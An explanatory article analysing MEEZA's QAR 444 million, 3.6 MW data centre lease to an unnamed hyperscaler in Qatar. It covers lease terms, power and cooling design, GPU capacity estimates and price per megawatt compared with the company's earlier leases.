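# MEEZA's QAR 444 million data centre lease in Qatar

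## What MEEZA announced and what it left out

On 2 December 2026 MEEZA, a Qatari company that runs data centres and manages computer systems for other organisations, announced a lease worth 444 million Qatari riyals (QAR), or about $122 million at the riyal's fixed rate of 3.64 to the dollar. Under the lease it will supply 3.6 megawatts (MW) of data centre capacity to an unnamed global cloud company. A data centre is a building that keeps large numbers of computers powered, cooled and connected. The customer will use the capacity for artificial intelligence (AI) and for cloud computing, which means renting out computing power and storage over the internet.

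These terms come from a trade magazine article about the announcement, Technical Review Middle East's *Qatar's cloud and AI capacity grows with QAR 444mn MEEZA deal*. The magazine described the customer as one of the world's fastest-growing cloud providers and the lease as part of a continuing partnership. It also quoted MEEZA's chief executive, Mohammed Ali Al-Ghaithani, on the deal's importance for Qatar as a place to invest in cloud infrastructure, but his quoted remarks add no commercial terms. The magazine paraphrased most of the announcement, so details it omitted may still appear in MEEZA's own release or in a filing with the Qatar Stock Exchange.

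### The company

MEEZA began in 2008 at Qatar Science & Technology Park in Doha as a provider of managed IT services, running computer systems for clients. Its legal name, MEEZA QSTP-LLC (Public), still includes the park's initials. In 2023 it listed half of its issued shares on the Qatar Stock Exchange, according to Baxtel, a data centre directory.

MEEZA's main businesses are still managed services and data centres. It also sells cloud and security services and smart-city systems, and in December 2025 it bought a majority stake in Blackarrow, a Qatari specialist in security, audiovisual and operational technology. MEEZA (2026) reported revenue of QAR 364.9 million for the first nine months of 2026, up 26.7% on a year earlier. Data centre revenue rose 13.9%, or QAR 16.1 million, which implies a total of about QAR 132 million, a little over a third of the company's revenue.

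MEEZA has five data centres, which it calls M-VAULTs. In June 2026 it handed over a 4 MW extension to a large cloud company, and it then put its total capacity at 18 MW "at full occupancy". This could mean that tenants have already taken all 18 MW, or that 18 MW is the total MEEZA can offer once they do. The December lease equals a fifth of that capacity. MEEZA plans to exceed 60 MW within about three years.

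### Hyperscalers, and why they rent

MEEZA's customer is a hyperscaler, a company that runs cloud computing at very large scale. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest. In an article about an earlier MEEZA lease for the business news site Zawya, Rai described hyperscalers as companies that operate networks of data centres. These networks explain much of their behaviour as tenants. A hyperscaler wants to sell roughly the same services in every country where it has customers, and some of those countries need only a small site.

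Hyperscalers build many of their own data centres, but building takes land, permits, a grid connection and a large payment before the first customer arrives. That is easier to justify for a huge campus than for a few megawatts. S&P Global (2025) wrote that hyperscalers want a presence in Egypt and Kenya, where the United Arab Emirates data centre operator Khazna is expanding, without the heavy up-front cost of construction. The comment was not about Qatar, but the same reasoning applies to a country of about three million people.

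A hyperscaler also has reasons to locate in Qatar. When MEEZA and Microsoft announced a private cloud service for the country in 2026, they cited government bodies and regulated industries that have to consider data residency, the requirement to keep certain data within national borders. A data centre abroad cannot meet that requirement, even if its electricity is cheaper. Distance also adds delay, which matters for some software.

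A hyperscaler that rents pays the operator's profit margin on top of the cost of the building, and it depends on the operator's construction schedule and maintenance. The operator gets a tenant that is likely to pay for many years. The law firm Freshfields says investors like data centres partly because long leases to creditworthy tenants produce stable and predictable cash flow. The operator can also borrow more easily against such a lease.

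### What each side supplies

Technical Review Middle East called the deal a leasing agreement. Its description fits a colocation lease, in which the operator supplies space, power and cooling, and the customer installs its own computers.

The operator provides the building and its grid connection, the equipment that carries electricity to the computer rooms, backup batteries and generators, and cooling. It also guards the site and brings in fibre-optic cables. The customer installs servers and network equipment, loads its own software and decides what to run. In an ordinary colocation lease, the operator has no access to the customer's data and no say over its computing.

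Telecompaper's *MIS wins Aramco contract to lease data centre infrastructure* describes a Saudi contract with a similar scope. Al Moammar Information Systems (MIS) will provide the oil company Aramco with services including racks (the cabinets that hold servers), cooling, power, connectivity and security. The agreement runs for five years with an option for two more. Its value depends on individual purchase orders, whereas MEEZA gave a single total for a stated amount of capacity.

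If the December deal is a typical colocation lease, the QAR 444 million pays for hosting, and the customer buys its servers and chips separately. Some of MEEZA's other contracts cover more than hosting. Under its 2026 agreement with Qai, a Qatari AI company, MEEZA hosts, monitors and manages Qai's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Technical Review Middle East's account doesn't indicate that MEEZA will provide similar services to the hyperscaler.

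The operator's main duty is to keep power and cooling running. MEEZA advertises a guaranteed uptime of 99.98% for its data centres, which allows about 1 hour and 45 minutes of interruption a year. The magazine repeated that figure in its profile of the company but did not present it as a term of the lease. The hyperscaler may have negotiated a stricter guarantee, and the penalty for missing the guaranteed uptime is unknown.

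### Why the lease is in megawatts

Unlike office landlords, who charge by floor area, data centre operators sell power and include the floor space. They do this because generators, batteries and transformers account for much of the cost of a data centre, and their size depends on power. A rack of ordinary servers might draw 10 kilowatts, while a rack packed with AI chips can draw 100 or more. 3.6 MW would therefore supply 360 racks at 10 kilowatts each, or 36 at 100 kilowatts each. The two groups would need very different amounts of floor space but place the same demand on the operator's equipment. They would also give off the same amount of heat, because almost all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat.

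The megawatt figure in such a lease normally refers to IT load, the electrical power available to the customer's computers. It excludes the power used for cooling and electrical losses, so the whole site draws more from the grid. Technical Review Middle East did not specify which measure MEEZA used. The 3.6 MW is most likely IT load, but if it covered the entire site, the computers would get less.

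The magazine also wrote of "operational" capacity. In MEEZA's earlier releases, the word seems to mean capacity that the customer will be able to use, whether or not MEEZA has built it yet. MEEZA (2025) promised another hyperscale tenant "an operational capacity of 6 Megawatts" in October 2025, and MEEZA (2026) used almost the same words for an 8 MW lease in September 2026. Both releases described a new campus and what it would provide in future.

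### What the QAR 444 million measures

The QAR 444 million contract value is the total that the customer is expected to pay over the term of the lease, not annual revenue or the amount MEEZA will spend on construction. Technical Review Middle East wrote of QAR 444 million "committed to new hyperscale capacity", which a reader could mistake for an investment budget, but elsewhere in the same article it correctly called the figure a leasing commitment.

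MEEZA did not disclose the length of the lease, so the yearly income can't be calculated from the contract value. As an illustration, QAR 444 million spread evenly would be QAR 44.4 million a year over ten years or QAR 29.6 million a year over fifteen. At the pace of the first nine months of 2026, MEEZA's data centre business earns about QAR 176 million a year, so the new lease would add roughly a quarter to that in the ten-year case and a sixth in the fifteen-year case.

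### The missing terms

Technical Review Middle East's account does not include:

- the customer's name
- the length of the lease
- the date on which it starts
- the building
- the payment schedule
- who pays for electricity
- either side's right to end the lease early

MEEZA disclosed more about its earlier leases. When it leased 1 MW to a hyperscaler in September 2024, The Peninsula's *MEEZA signs deal exceeding QR100m to deliver 1 megawatt data centre capacity* (2024) named the building, M-VAULT 4, and reported that the contract would end in 2036. In July 2025, MEEZA (2025) linked a lease to a specific 4 MW extension then under construction and gave the lease term as more than ten years. It disclosed much less about the 8 MW lease of September 2026, the largest in its history. MENA Startup Digest's *MEEZA Signs QR1 Billion Deal for 8MW Qatar Data Centre Capacity* lists the customer, duration,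 pricing structure, delivery schedule and location as undisclosed, along with whether MEEZA would deliver the capacity all at once or in stages. The December account has much the same gaps. The reason may be that hyperscalers often insist on confidentiality about where they operate and what they pay.

There are hints about the customer's identity. MEEZA described both this customer and its September tenant as one of the world's fastest-growing cloud providers. Qatar's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology, MCIT (2025), linked 4 MW and 6 MW expansions by MEEZA to the Qatari data centre of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. But the ministry said this a year before the December lease, so it isn't proof of who signed the lease.

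One of MEEZA's earlier leases runs for more than ten years and another had about twelve years left when MEEZA announced it, so a term of ten years or longer would fit the company's practice. Technical Review Middle East wrote of "long-term" commitments, which is consistent with such a term but too vague to use in calculations.

The start date depends on the building. A customer normally starts paying when the capacity is ready for service, meaning the customer has accepted the finished rooms and can use them. Income could begin fairly soon if MEEZA can fit the 3.6 MW into an existing building, but if it has to finish a new one, it will spend money for months or years before it receives any rent. The magazine mentioned a "dedicated hosting facility", which could mean a separate building or part of a larger one reserved for the customer.

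The payment schedule affects what the lease is worth even if the total stays the same. If the term is ten years, a flat rent would bring MEEZA QAR 44.4 million a year. A rent that rises by 3% a year, which is a common arrangement, would bring in about QAR 38.7 million in the first year and QAR 50.5 million in the last. The rising rent would be worth less to a company that has to repay construction loans, because more of the money would arrive later. An up-front fee would bring money in earlier, as would a clause that makes the customer pay for the full 3.6 MW from the first day, before it has installed all its machines.

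Electricity could change the meaning of the headline figure more than any of this. Computers drawing 3.6 MW continuously would use about 31.5 million kilowatt-hours a year, before cooling. Some colocation leases include electricity in the rent, while in others the operator meters it and bills the customer separately. If MEEZA's QAR 444 million includes electricity, part of it will go to the power supplier. If it does not, the whole sum is for the use of the data centre, and the customer's total cost will be higher than QAR 444 million.

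Whether MEEZA can count on the full QAR 444 million depends on the customer's termination rights. If the lease binds the customer for the entire term, or charges it most of the remaining rent for leaving early, the total is nearly guaranteed, provided that MEEZA delivers the capacity and keeps it running. If the customer can leave after five years for a small fee, far less is guaranteed, and MEEZA might have to find another tenant for rooms it had fitted out for this one.

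## How a data centre supplies 3.6 megawatts, and what that can run

A data centre takes in electricity at high voltage, lowers the voltage, carries the power to the racks and removes the heat. A fault at any stage can stop the computers, so operators install spare equipment. MEEZA has not published the electrical design for the December lease, but data centres of this kind follow a common pattern.

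### From the grid to the racks

A site drawing several megawatts typically connects to the grid at 11,000 volts or more. Its transformers lower this to about 400 volts, and switchgear, an assembly of large switches and circuit breakers, divides the power into separate circuits. When a cable or machine short-circuits, the nearest breaker cuts it off so the other circuits keep working. If a transformer fails, a replacement can take months to arrive, so operators usually install a spare or a second power route around it.

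The grid can also fail. In a discussion published by DatacenterDynamics, the engineer Rowan Peck explained that the certification company Uptime Institute counts a power cut as an expected event in its data centre standard. It regards the site's generators as the main source of power and the grid as a cheaper alternative, so the generators have to be able to carry the whole site, including the cooling.

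Diesel generators often need ten seconds or more to start, but a server shuts down after a few hundredths of a second without power. Batteries power the servers until the generators take over. The batteries are part of an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which also filters out spikes and sags in the voltage, according to Uptime Institute (2021). Running 3.6 MW of computers for five minutes takes 300 kilowatt-hours of stored energy, about as much as four or five electric cars hold.

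While the batteries power the computers, a transfer switch disconnects the grid and connects the generators. If the switch jams or the generators don't start, the computers stop when the batteries run out. Uptime Institute's standard requires at least 12 hours of fuel, according to Mission Critical Magazine's *The Uptime Institute's Owners Advisory Committee Provides First Recommended Enhancements*. For a site drawing 5 MW, that is roughly 16,000 litres of diesel. Uptime Institute also rules out generators with a limit on consecutive running hours for its two highest ratings, according to Caterpillar's *Application of Cat® Generator Sets in Tier III and Tier IV* (2013).

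Engineers measure spare equipment against N, the amount needed to carry the full load. If a site needs three generators, N+1 is four, and 2N is six in two independent sets. The site can still carry its full load after losing any one generator with N+1, or an entire set with 2N. In the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), 2N was the most common setup for power equipment at 44% of operators, and N+1 was the most common at 40%.

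Power travels from the UPS to the racks along two live paths at the Tier III level that MEEZA advertises, according to a Siemens summary of the standard. Each path must be able to carry the load alone, so that an electrician can shut one down while the customer's machines keep running.

The customer's own equipment also has backup power capacity inside the rack. *Hardware*, by the GPU maker NVIDIA, describes the GB200, a rack of AI chips that draws about 120 kW. Eight power shelves convert alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts and feed it to a metal bar that powers the computers. Each shelf can supply 33 kW, so any four of the eight can run the whole rack.

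Of the operators surveyed by Donnellan and colleagues, 47% had experienced an outage in the previous three years, and 56% of those who gave a main cause named power. In a separate Uptime Institute survey on power-related outages, 39% of responses cited UPS failures, 34% transfer switches and 28% generators. Much of the risk therefore lies in the equipment meant to protect the site from grid failures. Among operators that had suffered an outage, 89% thought better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it.

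### Removing the heat

Computers that draw 3.6 MW also give off 3.6 MW of heat. In an ordinary computer room, fans pull cold air through the servers and blow it out hot at the back. According to MEEZA's *Data Centre Services*, the company encloses the aisles that supply the cold air, which keeps the hot and cold air from mixing. Cooling units then pass the hot air over pipes of chilled water. Pumps send the warmed water to chillers, which work like large refrigerators and move the heat to equipment outdoors.

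If one cooling unit fails, part of the room warms up. A pump or chiller failure can affect the whole room unless a spare takes over, so operators use the same N+1 approach for cooling.

A power cut can also interrupt cooling, because chillers usually run on the generators, not the batteries, and can take minutes to restart while the servers, still on battery power, keep heating the room. Siemens's summary lists continuous cooling as a requirement only for Tier IV, the highest level. An operator can also provide it at Tier III, and has more reason to if the racks are dense, because dense racks overheat sooner.

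### Power usage effectiveness and Doha's climate

The standard measure of how much extra power a site needs for cooling and electrical losses is power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total site power ÷ power used by the computers

At a PUE of 1.0, all the electricity would reach the computers. At an assumed PUE of 1.4, the December lease would require 3.6 × 1.4 = 5.04 MW, or about 44 gigawatt-hours (GWh) over the 8,760 hours of a year. Cooling and other overhead would use 12.6 GWh of that. These figures are for full load, and actual use would be lower whenever the customer's machines were idle or some racks were empty.

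MEEZA does not appear to publish the PUE of its data centres, and figures for individual sites elsewhere in the Gulf are hard to find. Donnellan and colleagues found a worldwide average of 1.52. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an average weighted by facility size of 1.36, which is lower because large data centres tend to be newer and more efficient. For 3.6 MW at full load, the two averages imply electricity use of about 48 and 43 GWh a year. A PUE of 1.4, which lies between them, is a reasonable assumption for a modern building.

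Doha's climate makes a low PUE harder to reach. Donnellan and colleagues say new data centres routinely achieve 1.3 or better where they can cool with outside air or evaporating water, but they expect construction in desert and subtropical regions to slow the industry's progress. Average summer highs in Doha exceed 40°C, far too hot for outside air to cool ordinary servers.

Evaporation cools less effectively in coastal Doha than in a dry desert, because humid air from the Gulf already holds a lot of water and less can evaporate into it. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* notes that using water on site can often lower PUE. But Qatar gets most of its tap water from desalination, and PUE leaves out the energy this takes because it is used elsewhere.

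MEEZA therefore probably depends on chillers for much of the year, which use more electricity in hot weather because they have to push heat into hotter air. The annual average PUE determines the electricity bill, but MEEZA has to size its grid connection and generators for the worst summer afternoon, when the PUE could be well above 1.4.

### Tier III and the uptime guarantee

Uptime Institute rates data centres from Tier I to Tier IV. A Tier I site has a UPS, generators and cooling but has to shut down for maintenance. Tier II adds spare components. At Tier III, staff can take any component or distribution path out of service for planned work while the computers keep running. Tier IV also protects the computers from an unexpected failure of any single component or path.

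A single fault can still stop the computers in a Tier III data centre. According to Uptime Institute's *Tier Certification*, a Tier III site is "still exposed to an equipment failure or operator error". Spare equipment will cover many such failures, but the rating doesn't require it to cover all of them.

Uptime Institute certifies designs and finished buildings separately. To certify a building, its consultants inspect the equipment and finish by cutting the power as a test. Uptime Institute estimates that builders execute more than 85% of designs incorrectly, though it sells the inspections that find the mistakes. MEEZA (2021) reported both certificates for M-VAULT 2 and called it the only data centre in Qatar with that level of certification. It is unknown whether the rooms in the December lease have either certificate.

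The 99.98% uptime guarantee is MEEZA's own commitment, not part of the Tier III rating. Uptime Institute stopped linking its tiers to expected downtime in 2009, because how staff run a site can matter as much as its design. The guarantee permits 1.75 hours of interruption a year (0.02% of 8,760 hours), which could be one long outage or 105 one-minute outages. For a cloud company, the short outages could be much worse, since each might force thousands of servers to restart.

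The downtime allowed also depends on the measurement period. If the contract applied the guarantee month by month, MEEZA would be allowed less than nine minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A competitor, Equinix, advertises guaranteed uptime of more than 99.9999% at its data centres, including one in Muscat, Oman. That allows about 32 seconds of downtime a year, a 200th of what MEEZA's guarantee permits. An uptime guarantee usually entitles the customer to a credit against its bill when the operator misses the target, so the figure partly reflects how much refund risk the operator will accept. The difference therefore doesn't prove that Equinix's equipment is 200 times less likely to stop.

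### Rack density and liquid cooling

Rack density, the power that one rack draws, is still low in most data centres. According to Donnellan and colleagues, the typical rack averages 7.8 kW, excluding a small number of very dense sites. Only 24% of operators had any racks of 30 kW or more, up from 19% a year earlier.

MEEZA's older buildings seem to fit this pattern. In the Data Center Map directory, *MEEZA (M-VAULT 2)* gives a maximum of 4 kW per rack, and *MEEZA (M-VAULT 3)* gives 8 kW. The listings may be out of date, and an operator can upgrade part of a building. MEEZA has promised "high-density power" to Qai, the Qatari company whose GPUs it hosts. Qai's chief operating officer said that MEEZA had enabled Qai to install the most advanced chips "compatible with the data centre infrastructure", which suggests that the building limited which chips Qai could use.

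AI racks are dense because their chips work on the same problem and constantly exchange data. Putting the chips close together allows short, fast connections, but it also concentrates the heat. To remove 120 kW of heat from a rack with air that warms by 10°C as it passes through, fans would have to move about 10 cubic metres of air a second. Water that warms by the same amount would remove that heat at a flow of about 3 litres a second.

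Manufacturers have therefore moved from air to liquid cooling in stages. In the GB200, liquid flows through metal plates attached to the main chips, while fans cool the networking and storage parts. Its successor, the GB300, sends 118 kW of heat into liquid and 18 kW into air, according to Lenovo, which sells a version of it. NVIDIA cools its newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, entirely with liquid.

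A liquid-cooled room, unlike an air-cooled one, needs a coolant distribution unit. Liquid runs in a closed loop between this unit and the racks, and the unit passes the heat to the building's water system. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* includes a unit that can remove 1,800 kW, so two would match the entire 3.6 MW. Each has a spare pump and two power feeds, because the chips would quickly overheat if the liquid stopped moving. The liquid can also leak, so NVIDIA builds leak detectors into its GB200 racks.

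Liquid cooling could help with Doha's heat because Vera Rubin racks can take in water as warm as 45°C. On a 25°C winter day, outdoor radiators with fans could cool the returning water to 45°C without chillers, and humidity wouldn't matter because the radiators don't rely on evaporation. On a 43°C afternoon, the air would be barely cooler than 45°C, so the radiators would do very little. NVIDIA expects a site in Arizona, where summers are about as hot, to need some extra cooling for much of the year and chillers in the hottest conditions. MEEZA would probably have to install chillers for such racks too, but could run them less.

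### How many AI chips 3.6 MW could power

The number of racks that fit within the lease's power limit is:

racks = 3,600 kW ÷ power per rack in kW, rounded down

NVIDIA's current rack model, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 GPUs. Its highest stated power is 227 kW. Dividing 3,600 kW by 227 kW gives 15.9, so 3.6 megawatts is enough for 15 complete racks, or 1,080 GPUs.

Older or less dense hardware draws a different amount of power per rack. Lenovo rates the GB300 rack at 135 kW, with peaks of up to 155 kW. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* describes a standard rack with four DGX B300 computers, which together contain 32 GPUs and draw about 56 kW.

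| Hardware | Power per rack | GPUs per rack | Racks in 3.6 MW | Total GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 227 kW | 72 | 15 | 1,080 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 135 kW | 72 | 26 | 1,872 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 120 kW | 72 | 30 | 2,160 |
| DGX B300 | 56 kW | 32 | 64 | 2,048 |

A 3.6-megawatt supply can run fewer of the newest chips than of older ones, but each new chip does far more work. NVIDIA projects that Vera Rubin will produce up to ten times as much text per megawatt as the GB200 on one language model.

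The December lease could power at most 1,080 GPUs in Vera Rubin racks running at full power, which would leave only 195 kW for the storage and network equipment outside the GPU racks. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allots 5 MW to 16 racks, although the racks need only 3.63 MW. If the 5 MW includes cooling, the plan is close to MEEZA's 5.04 MW for the whole site. If it covers only IT equipment, the same ratio would limit the lease to 11 racks, or 792 GPUs.

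A customer could fit more chips by running them below full power. NVIDIA sells software that shifts unused power between racks, and plans for 40,000 Vera Rubin GPUs in a 100 MW site that uses it. At that ratio, 3.6 MW would support 1,440 GPUs.

Sudden changes in demand also affect how much equipment 3.6 megawatts can run. During training, thousands of chips can start and pause together, and the resulting peaks in demand have to stay within the limits of the electrical equipment. NVIDIA found that storing energy in a rack's power supplies cut peak demand by 30% while it trained a language model.

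All these figures assume that the customer fills the space with AI hardware. It may install ordinary servers instead, or a mixture.

### Compared with the largest AI data centres

The largest AI data centres are hundreds of times bigger. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 946 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That is about 263 times the December lease. By November 2026 an Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle had overtaken it in power, with 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 still had the most computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

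Epoch AI bases these estimates on evidence such as satellite images and permits, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Colossus 2 could therefore plausibly be about 190 to 370 times the size of MEEZA's lease. Epoch AI generally tracks sites planned to reach at least about 100 MW, with a lower threshold outside the United States. MEEZA plans a total of 60 MW across all its data centres, which would still be below the main threshold.

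Still, 3.6 MW of the newest chips, or 15 Vera Rubin racks, could run many copies of a trillion-parameter model for customers in Qatar. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and at one byte each, a trillion of them take up about 1 terabyte. Each rack has 20.7 terabytes of GPU memory.

They could also train models. If 1,080 GPUs ran at 40% of NVIDIA's rated speed for 8-bit training, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about the same total. Developers now use far more computing power for their leading models, which is why they build sites like Colossus 2.

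## What the price implies

MEEZA's customer will pay about QAR 123 million, or $34 million, per megawatt over the lease (QAR 444 million ÷ 3.6 MW). MEEZA has not disclosed the length of the lease, so the yearly rent can't be calculated. The company's earlier leases to hyperscalers suggest about 14 to 15 years, though a shorter lease at a higher rent would produce the same total.

The price per megawatt also depends on what MEEZA counts as a megawatt. MEEZA's *Announcement of Intention to Float on the Qatar Stock Exchange* (2023) gives the total capacity of its five data centres as 24.4 MW, while its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives 14 MW of "IT capacity" for five data centres. The larger number probably includes power for cooling and other building equipment. MEEZA most likely measures these leases by IT load, because it reached its current total of 18 MW by adding a 4 MW hyperscale extension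 to the 14 MW. If the 3.6 MW were total site power instead, the same ratio would leave only about 2.1 MW for the computers, and the price would be roughly QAR 215 million per megawatt, far more than in any of MEEZA's other leases.

### MEEZA's leases to hyperscalers

MEEZA has announced at least five leases to hyperscalers since September 2024. The earliest added 1 MW to an existing contract. Qatar News Agency's *MEEZA Signs Deal Exceeding QR 100 Million* describes that lease's value as covering the "remaining contract period", which ends in 2036.

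| Announced | Contract value (QAR) | Capacity | Value per MW (QAR) | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Over 100 million | 1 MW | Over 100 million | To 2036, about 12 years | Qatar News Agency |
| July 2025 | Over 350 million | 4 MW | Over 87.5 million | More than 10 years | MEEZA |
| October 2025 | Over 750 million | 6 MW | Over 125 million | Undisclosed | MEEZA |
| September 2026 | Over 1 billion | 8 MW | Over 125 million | Undisclosed | MEEZA |
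| December 2026 | 444 million | 3.6 MW | 123 million | Undisclosed | Technical Review Middle East |

The first four values are lower bounds because of the word "over". If "over QAR 1 billion" meant QAR 1.05 billion, for example, the September 2026 lease would be worth QAR 131 million per megawatt. Even so, the three most recent leases have similar values per megawatt, and the two before them are clearly lower.

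### The rent for different lease lengths

Data centre operators usually quote rent in dollars per kilowatt per month:

monthly rent per kW = contract value ÷ (capacity in kW × number of months)

Over ten years, the December lease works out at $122 million ÷ (3,600 × 120), or about $282. A longer lease spreads the same total over more months:

| Assumed length | Average yearly rent | Yearly rent per MW | Monthly rent per kW |
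|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | QAR 44.4 million | QAR 12.3 million | $282 |
| 12 years | QAR 37.0 million | QAR 10.3 million | $235 |
| 15 years | QAR 29.6 million | QAR 8.2 million | $188 |

These averages hold only if the whole QAR 444 million is rent and the customer pays for all 3.6 MW from the start. If the customer took the capacity in stages, it would pay more for each kilowatt in use.

MEEZA would prefer the shorter lease for the same total, because money that arrives sooner is worth more. At an assumed discount rate of 8% a year, ten equal annual payments would be worth about QAR 298 million today, and fifteen would be worth about QAR 253 million.

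MEEZA's average revenue per megawatt is a rough check on these rents. MEEZA (2025) reported data centre revenue of QAR 77.7 million for the first half of 2025, when it had 14 MW. That is about QAR 11.1 million per megawatt per year, or $254 per kilowatt per month. At that rate, the December lease would last about 11 years.

But the average probably overstates what a hyperscaler pays. It includes electricity, a one-off adjustment that raised revenue in the second quarter, and income from government bodies and local companies. Customers that rent a few racks generally pay more per kilowatt than those that take several megawatts.

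Rents in other countries are a weaker guide. Brokers often publish asking rents for a few hundred kilowatts, excluding electricity, while hyperscalers negotiate privately for much more capacity. A published rent of $200 per kilowatt would be lower than the ten-year figure for the December lease but higher than the fifteen-year one.

### Longer leases or higher rents

Two of MEEZA's earlier leases have both a published value and an approximate length. The 2024 lease was worth just over QAR 100 million for about 12 years of 1 MW, or roughly QAR 8.3 million per megawatt a year. The July 2025 lease's value and ten-year length are both minimums. Together they give QAR 8.75 million per megawatt a year, but the actual rate could be higher or lower.

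A range of QAR 8 to 9 million therefore seems reasonable for the older rents. Dividing QAR 123 million by those figures gives 13.7 to 15.4 years. If the December customer pays a similar rent, its lease probably lasts about 14 to 15 years. This is an inference from other contracts, and MEEZA has not confirmed it.

A single rent of about QAR 8.3 million per megawatt a year could explain all five leases. At that rent, 12 years comes to QAR 100 million per megawatt, the 2024 value. About 10.5 years comes to QAR 87.5 million, which fits the July 2025 lease and its term of "more than 10 years". Fifteen years comes to QAR 125 million, almost exactly the value of the last three leases.

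MEEZA already had contracts of that length in 2023, when it told investors in its flotation announcement that some important data centre contracts lasted up to 15 years. The 2024 customer may have had one of them, since a 15-year contract ending in 2036 would have started in 2021. If so, its additional megawatt would have had a lower total value simply because three years of the contract had already passed.

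The other explanation is that MEEZA now charges more. The December rent would have to be about 23% above the 2024 rate for a 12-year lease, or about 48% above for a ten-year lease. Some increase is plausible, because MEEZA told investors in August 2025 that competition in AI was adding to demand, and it may be able to charge more for buildings designed for newer hardware. According to MEEZA's *Q3 2025 Investor Conference Call Transcript* (2025), the new campus for the October 2025 lease can switch from air to liquid cooling if the customer requires it.

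However, most of the rise happened too quickly for higher rents alone to be a convincing explanation. The minimum value per megawatt rose 43% between July and October 2025, from QAR 87.5 million to QAR 125 million, then barely changed over the next 14 months. A move from leases of around ten years to around fifteen would produce that pattern without any increase in rent.

Construction costs don't explain the jump either, because MEEZA (2026) said its newer buildings cost less per megawatt. A different customer with less bargaining power could have agreed to a higher rent, but the releases don't identify the customers.

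James Corby, MEEZA's chief financial officer, said only that the October 2025 lease had a "typical hyperscaler duration", and declined to disclose the rent. A longer lease probably accounts for most of the increase in value per megawatt. The increase could also reflect both a longer lease and a higher rent, since a 13-year lease would need a rent only 14% above the 2024 rate.

### What else the total may include

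All these estimates treat the contract value as rent. If MEEZA also counted other charges, the rent would be lower or the lease shorter. Comparing the December lease with earlier ones avoids part of this problem if MEEZA calculated all the values the same way.

#### Electricity

MEEZA passes the cost of electricity on to its hyperscale customers. In April 2026 Corby explained that this cost appears in both revenue and cost of sales (MEEZA, 2026), so both rise when a customer turns on more computers. This explains how MEEZA records the money each quarter, but not whether the QAR 444 million includes a forecast of the customer's electricity bills.

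Those bills could be large. If the site used 44 GWh a year, every QAR 0.10 on the price of a kilowatt-hour would add QAR 4.4 million to the yearly bill, or about QAR 66 million over 15 years, which is 15% of the contract value. The bills would also be hard to forecast, because nobody knows how heavily the customer will use its computers in ten years. MEEZA therefore had a reason to leave electricity out of the total, but it may not have done so.

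The new 4 MW extension shows how hard it is to separate electricity from rent. In July 2026 an investor asked MEEZA how much revenue the extension would bring in during the third quarter. Corby said it could be around QAR 8 million, depending on how quickly the customer's electricity use increased. At that rate, annual revenue would be QAR 8 million per megawatt, close to the rent estimated from the older leases. Since the figure includes some electricity, the rent alone would be lower.

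MEEZA reported that its data centre revenue for the first six months of 2026 was QAR 1.6 million higher than a year earlier, and that the increase over nine months was QAR 16.1 million. Revenue in the third quarter alone therefore rose by about QAR 14.5 million. That is nearly QAR 6 million more than the QAR 8.75 million a quarter that a lease worth QAR 350 million over ten years would bring in at a flat rent. Electricity could account for some of the difference, and work on the customer's rooms or growth from other tenants for the rest, but MEEZA did not publish a breakdown.

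#### Fit-out work

Fit-out means preparing rooms for a particular customer, such as by installing racks, security cages and cabling. MEEZA counts revenue from this work as data centre revenue. In the first half of 2026, it did some fit-out for hyperscalers at a lower profit margin than it earns on ordinary hosting.

If the QAR 444 million for the December lease includes a one-time fit-out charge, the rent is lower than the total suggests. If that charge were 10% of the total, the rent would be QAR 111 million per megawatt, which would cover about 13 years at the 2024 rate instead of nearly 15.

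#### Rent increases

The October 2025 lease has an escalator clause, which MEEZA said would raise the price in line with inflation during the contract. The December lease may have a similar clause, since it seems to belong to the same group of deals.

With an assumed 2% increase each year, rent in a 15-year lease would start at about $163 per kilowatt per month and reach $215 in the last year if the QAR 444 million includes those increases. If MEEZA instead multiplied the first year's rent by 15, the customer would eventually pay about QAR 512 million.

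Annual rent increases make little difference to the estimated length of the December lease if the 2024 lease had them too. If both leases had the same starting rent and 2% annual increases, the December lease would last about 14.4 years, compared with 14.8 years if rents were flat.

### Contract value and investment

The QAR 444 million is payment for the use of a data centre, not a hyperscaler's investment in Qatar. For its wider expansion, MEEZA (2026) expects to invest QAR 2 billion over four years to increase its capacity from 14 MW to 62 MW. At the chief executive's rough figure of $10 million per megawatt, building 3.6 MW would cost about QAR 131 million, less than a third of the value of the lease.

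Adding the QAR 444 million to the QAR 2 billion would count some of the same money twice, because MEEZA borrows to build the data centres and repays the loans from the rent. The five leases in the table are together worth at least QAR 2.64 billion. That is the income MEEZA expects from its buildings, and it does not mean that Qatar also gains QAR 2.64 billion of construction.

Any servers and network equipment the customer buys for the site would be a separate investment. The amount could vary widely, because 3.6 MW of the latest AI hardware costs far more than 3.6 MW of ordinary servers.

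A new lease first adds to MEEZA's backlog, the revenue it has under contract but has not yet earned. The company signed contracts worth QAR 1.4 billion in 2025, including at least QAR 1.1 billion from the July and October leases. Its revenue that year was only QAR 403 million, with nothing from either lease because the capacity was not ready. By July 2026 its backlog was around QAR 3 billion. The September and December leases have since added at least QAR 1.44 billion, which MEEZA will record as revenue gradually once the customers can use the space.

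## What it costs MEEZA to build and finance the capacity

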